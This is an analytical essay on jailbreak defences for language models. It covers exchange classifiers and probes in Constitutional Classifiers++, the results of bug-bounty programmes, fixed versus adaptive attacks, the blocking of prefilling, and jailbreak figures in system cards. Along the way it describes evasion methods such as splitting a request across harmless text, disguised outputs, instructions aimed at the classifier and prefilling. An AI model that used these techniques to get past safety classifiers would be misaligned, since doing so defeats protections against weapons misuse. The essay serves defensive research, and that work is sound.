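*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that Anthropic's researchers later found in this design. An attacker could hide a request from the input classifier by scattering pieces of it through a long harmless text, then have the model put them together. An attacker could also get the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so that nobody could understand it without the prompt.

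Suppose a customer gives every suspect in a novel the name of a flower, then asks the bookshop chatbot for a gift that suits the last page. If the chatbot answers "A tulip", that reveals the culprit when read with the prompt, but it looks like gardening advice to a classifier that reads only the answer.

Better training of the two classifiers can't fully solve this. The input classifier gives prompt x a score f(x), the output classifier gives answer y a score g(y), and the system blocks an exchange if either score is too high. Suppose x and y are harmful together, but x could also receive a harmless answer and y could also follow a harmless prompt. The system can block the harmful pair only by blocking x with every answer or y with every prompt, and either choice also blocks a harmless exchange. A classifier that gives the prompt and answer a joint score h(x, y) can block the harmful pair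 and still allow the harmless ones.

Cunningham and colleagues call such a classifier an *exchange classifier*. It first reads the prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, with the whole conversation as context. They found that scattered requests often become detectable once the answer begins, because the model tends to reassemble the pieces in forms that resemble ciphers. The classifier can connect the turns of one conversation, but it can't connect separate conversations.

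These disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly in the normal format, but only 32.3% and 49.0% under two attacks that combined scattering with disguised output. The gap between the two attacks concerns Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that lower the model's accuracy less.

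The researchers offered rewards for breaking four versions of the system. A *high-risk vulnerability* is an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight questions about weapons with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The table shows the amount of computation relative to the older design and the share of ordinary traffic refused.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Refusals |
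|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the separate classifiers, but this is weak evidence because there were so few cases. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and the discoveries were independent, the exchange classifier would do at least this well about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a result that favourable would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The comparison is still rough because the systems guarded different models and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some of the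 tests.

Most of the apparent fall in refusals since 2025 doesn't come from the new design. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the plain exchange classifier. Its rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which few people presumably asked about chemistry or biology, so the average could be low even if scientists were refused more often. The 2025 paper found a more noticeable increase in refusals for chemistry questions, and the probe in the newer work flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

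### Cheap checks on every token

The final system is inexpensive because it runs a full classifier on only about 5.5% of traffic. A probe reads the guarded model's own activity at every token and sends suspicious exchanges to the classifier. The system then decides on the basis of

0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (classifier score).

The probe adds almost no computation. In the researchers' example of an open 27-billion-parameter model, a probe on all layers takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

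Training such a probe raises a problem about order. Each example has a single label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often starts harmlessly. Ordinary training would push the probe to call the harmless opening harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, giving z̄ₜ at position t, and weight the error there by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ),

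with τ set to 1. If three positions scored −4, −4 and 2, the last would get 99.5% of the weight. The probe can thus call the opening harmless at almost no cost and react when the harm appears. If it confidently flags any part of a harmless exchange, that part dominates the error and training corrects it strongly.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier tests, attacks got past the probe about 1.4% of the time. Combining the probe with a small classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, apparently because their mistakes were more independent. This might help with scrambled or scattered text, because a separate classifier has to decode the text for itself, while the probe reads the activity of a model that may already have decoded it. But the published vulnerability counts combine all kinds of attack, so they don't show how well the system handles reordered words.

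People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, well below the estimated effort in the 2025 tests. They found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Expert testers outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two exchange classifiers, after substantial effort and with automated tools.

### Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

The success of those experts shows why the testing method matters. In a *fixed* test, researchers collect jailbreaks and run them against a new defence. An *adaptive* attacker knows about the defence and changes the attack until it works.

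In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) compared the two while trying to prevent one kind of harm, help with making a bomb. Their attackers could read the classifiers' instructions and see token probabilities, which is more access than an ordinary user has. For each attack, the researchers calculated the share of harmless requests a classifier would have to refuse to block every successful attempt they had found. They considered a defence broken if this share exceeded 5%.

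| Classifier | Fixed attacks | PAIR | Instructions aimed at the classifier | Searched strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, short prompt | 0% | 5.83% | 37.88% | 38.26% |
| Llama Guard 2, full prompt | 0% | 6.45% | 36.52% | 23.47% |
| HarmBench, Mistral | 0% | 0.35% | 30.68% | 100% |
| HarmBench, Llama | 0% | 0.25% | 65.09% | 30.56% |
| HarmBench, GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 100% | not tested |
| The researchers' own | 100% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

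Each of the five existing classifiers passed the fixed test but failed against at least one attack that the researchers had tuned to it. The GPT-4o classifier was otherwise the strongest, but it did worst against instructions aimed at the classifier, possibly because a more capable model is also better at following instructions.

The researchers' own classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together, resisted all the tuned attacks. However, they had repeatedly improved it while attacking it, so it was partly tested on the same problems used to develop it. It then failed on one of the 321 fixed attacks. Because it has no adjustable threshold, blocking that attack would have meant refusing everything, which explains the 100% figure. An adaptive test can miss a weakness that an old jailbreak exposes, so a defence needs to be tested against both adaptive and fixed attacks.

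Training a model on known attacks had a similar limit. Wang and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 3,725 recorded attacks. PAIR then had no real success against any of them, but a request the researchers wrote by hand still worked in 10% to 60% of attempts.

The earlier trials did little adaptive testing of most defences, so the low attack success rates probably overstate the protection. The problem may be worse for defences against reordering, because an attacker who can observe the responses can keep trying new arrangements.

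### Closing the assistant's turn

A provider can also stop outsiders from writing the start of an answer, a practice called prefilling. Anthropic blocks it for some models by returning an error when a request ends with an unfinished assistant message. According to its *Migration guide*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later models, including Sonnet 5, no longer support prefilling. For developers who had used it to control the format of an answer, the guide recommends structured outputs or instructions in the system message.

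The rule also seems to apply when another company hosts the model. *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, a post by cormierjohn on the user forum of the data company Databricks, quotes the same kind of error for Claude Opus 4.7.

Blocking prefilling at the interface is in one way more reliable than training a model to resist it. The software checks who wrote the last message, not whether the text is harmful, so attackers can't get around it by rewording the prefilled opening. But the check covers only the last message, so it doesn't stop attackers from editing earlier turns or using adversarial strings that make a compliant opening more likely.

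These safeguards don't protect an open-weight model that people run themselves, because their own software assembles the text the model reads. A company that hosts such a model can block prefilling on its own service, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model elsewhere.

### Results in system cards

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a *system card*, a report on its abilities and risks. In recent cards, Anthropic gives some of its results on conversations as comparisons with earlier models. The card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes the model's behaviour over several turns as in line with that of Opus 4.8, although its answers tended to be longer and more detailed than desirable in some contexts that involve reducing harm. On a new set of conversations about elections, it gave fewer failed or borderline responses than Opus 4.8. Such comparisons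 can show that a model hasn't become worse, but not how often a determined attacker would succeed.

In both single messages and conversations, Opus 5 also handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in Claude.ai's system prompt than through the API without a system prompt. Tests of Claude.ai may therefore overstate how well the model handles such requests in applications that other developers build on it.

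For Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), Anthropic updated its conversation tests to keep up with new kinds of attack and found overall performance comparable to Sonnet 4.6. Updating the tests is sensible because models can improve on familiar attacks without becoming safer against new ones. But readers then can't compare scores across cards unless the developer also runs the older model on the new tests.

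Outside tests sometimes give absolute figures. VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, a company that tests AI systems, measured a jailbreak success rate on GPT-5.2 of 4.3% at baseline and 78.5% in conversations. It also reports that OpenAI's own card for the model had no equivalent figures. The increase is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, since 35 independent attempts with a 4.3% chance each would produce at least one success about 78.5% of the time.
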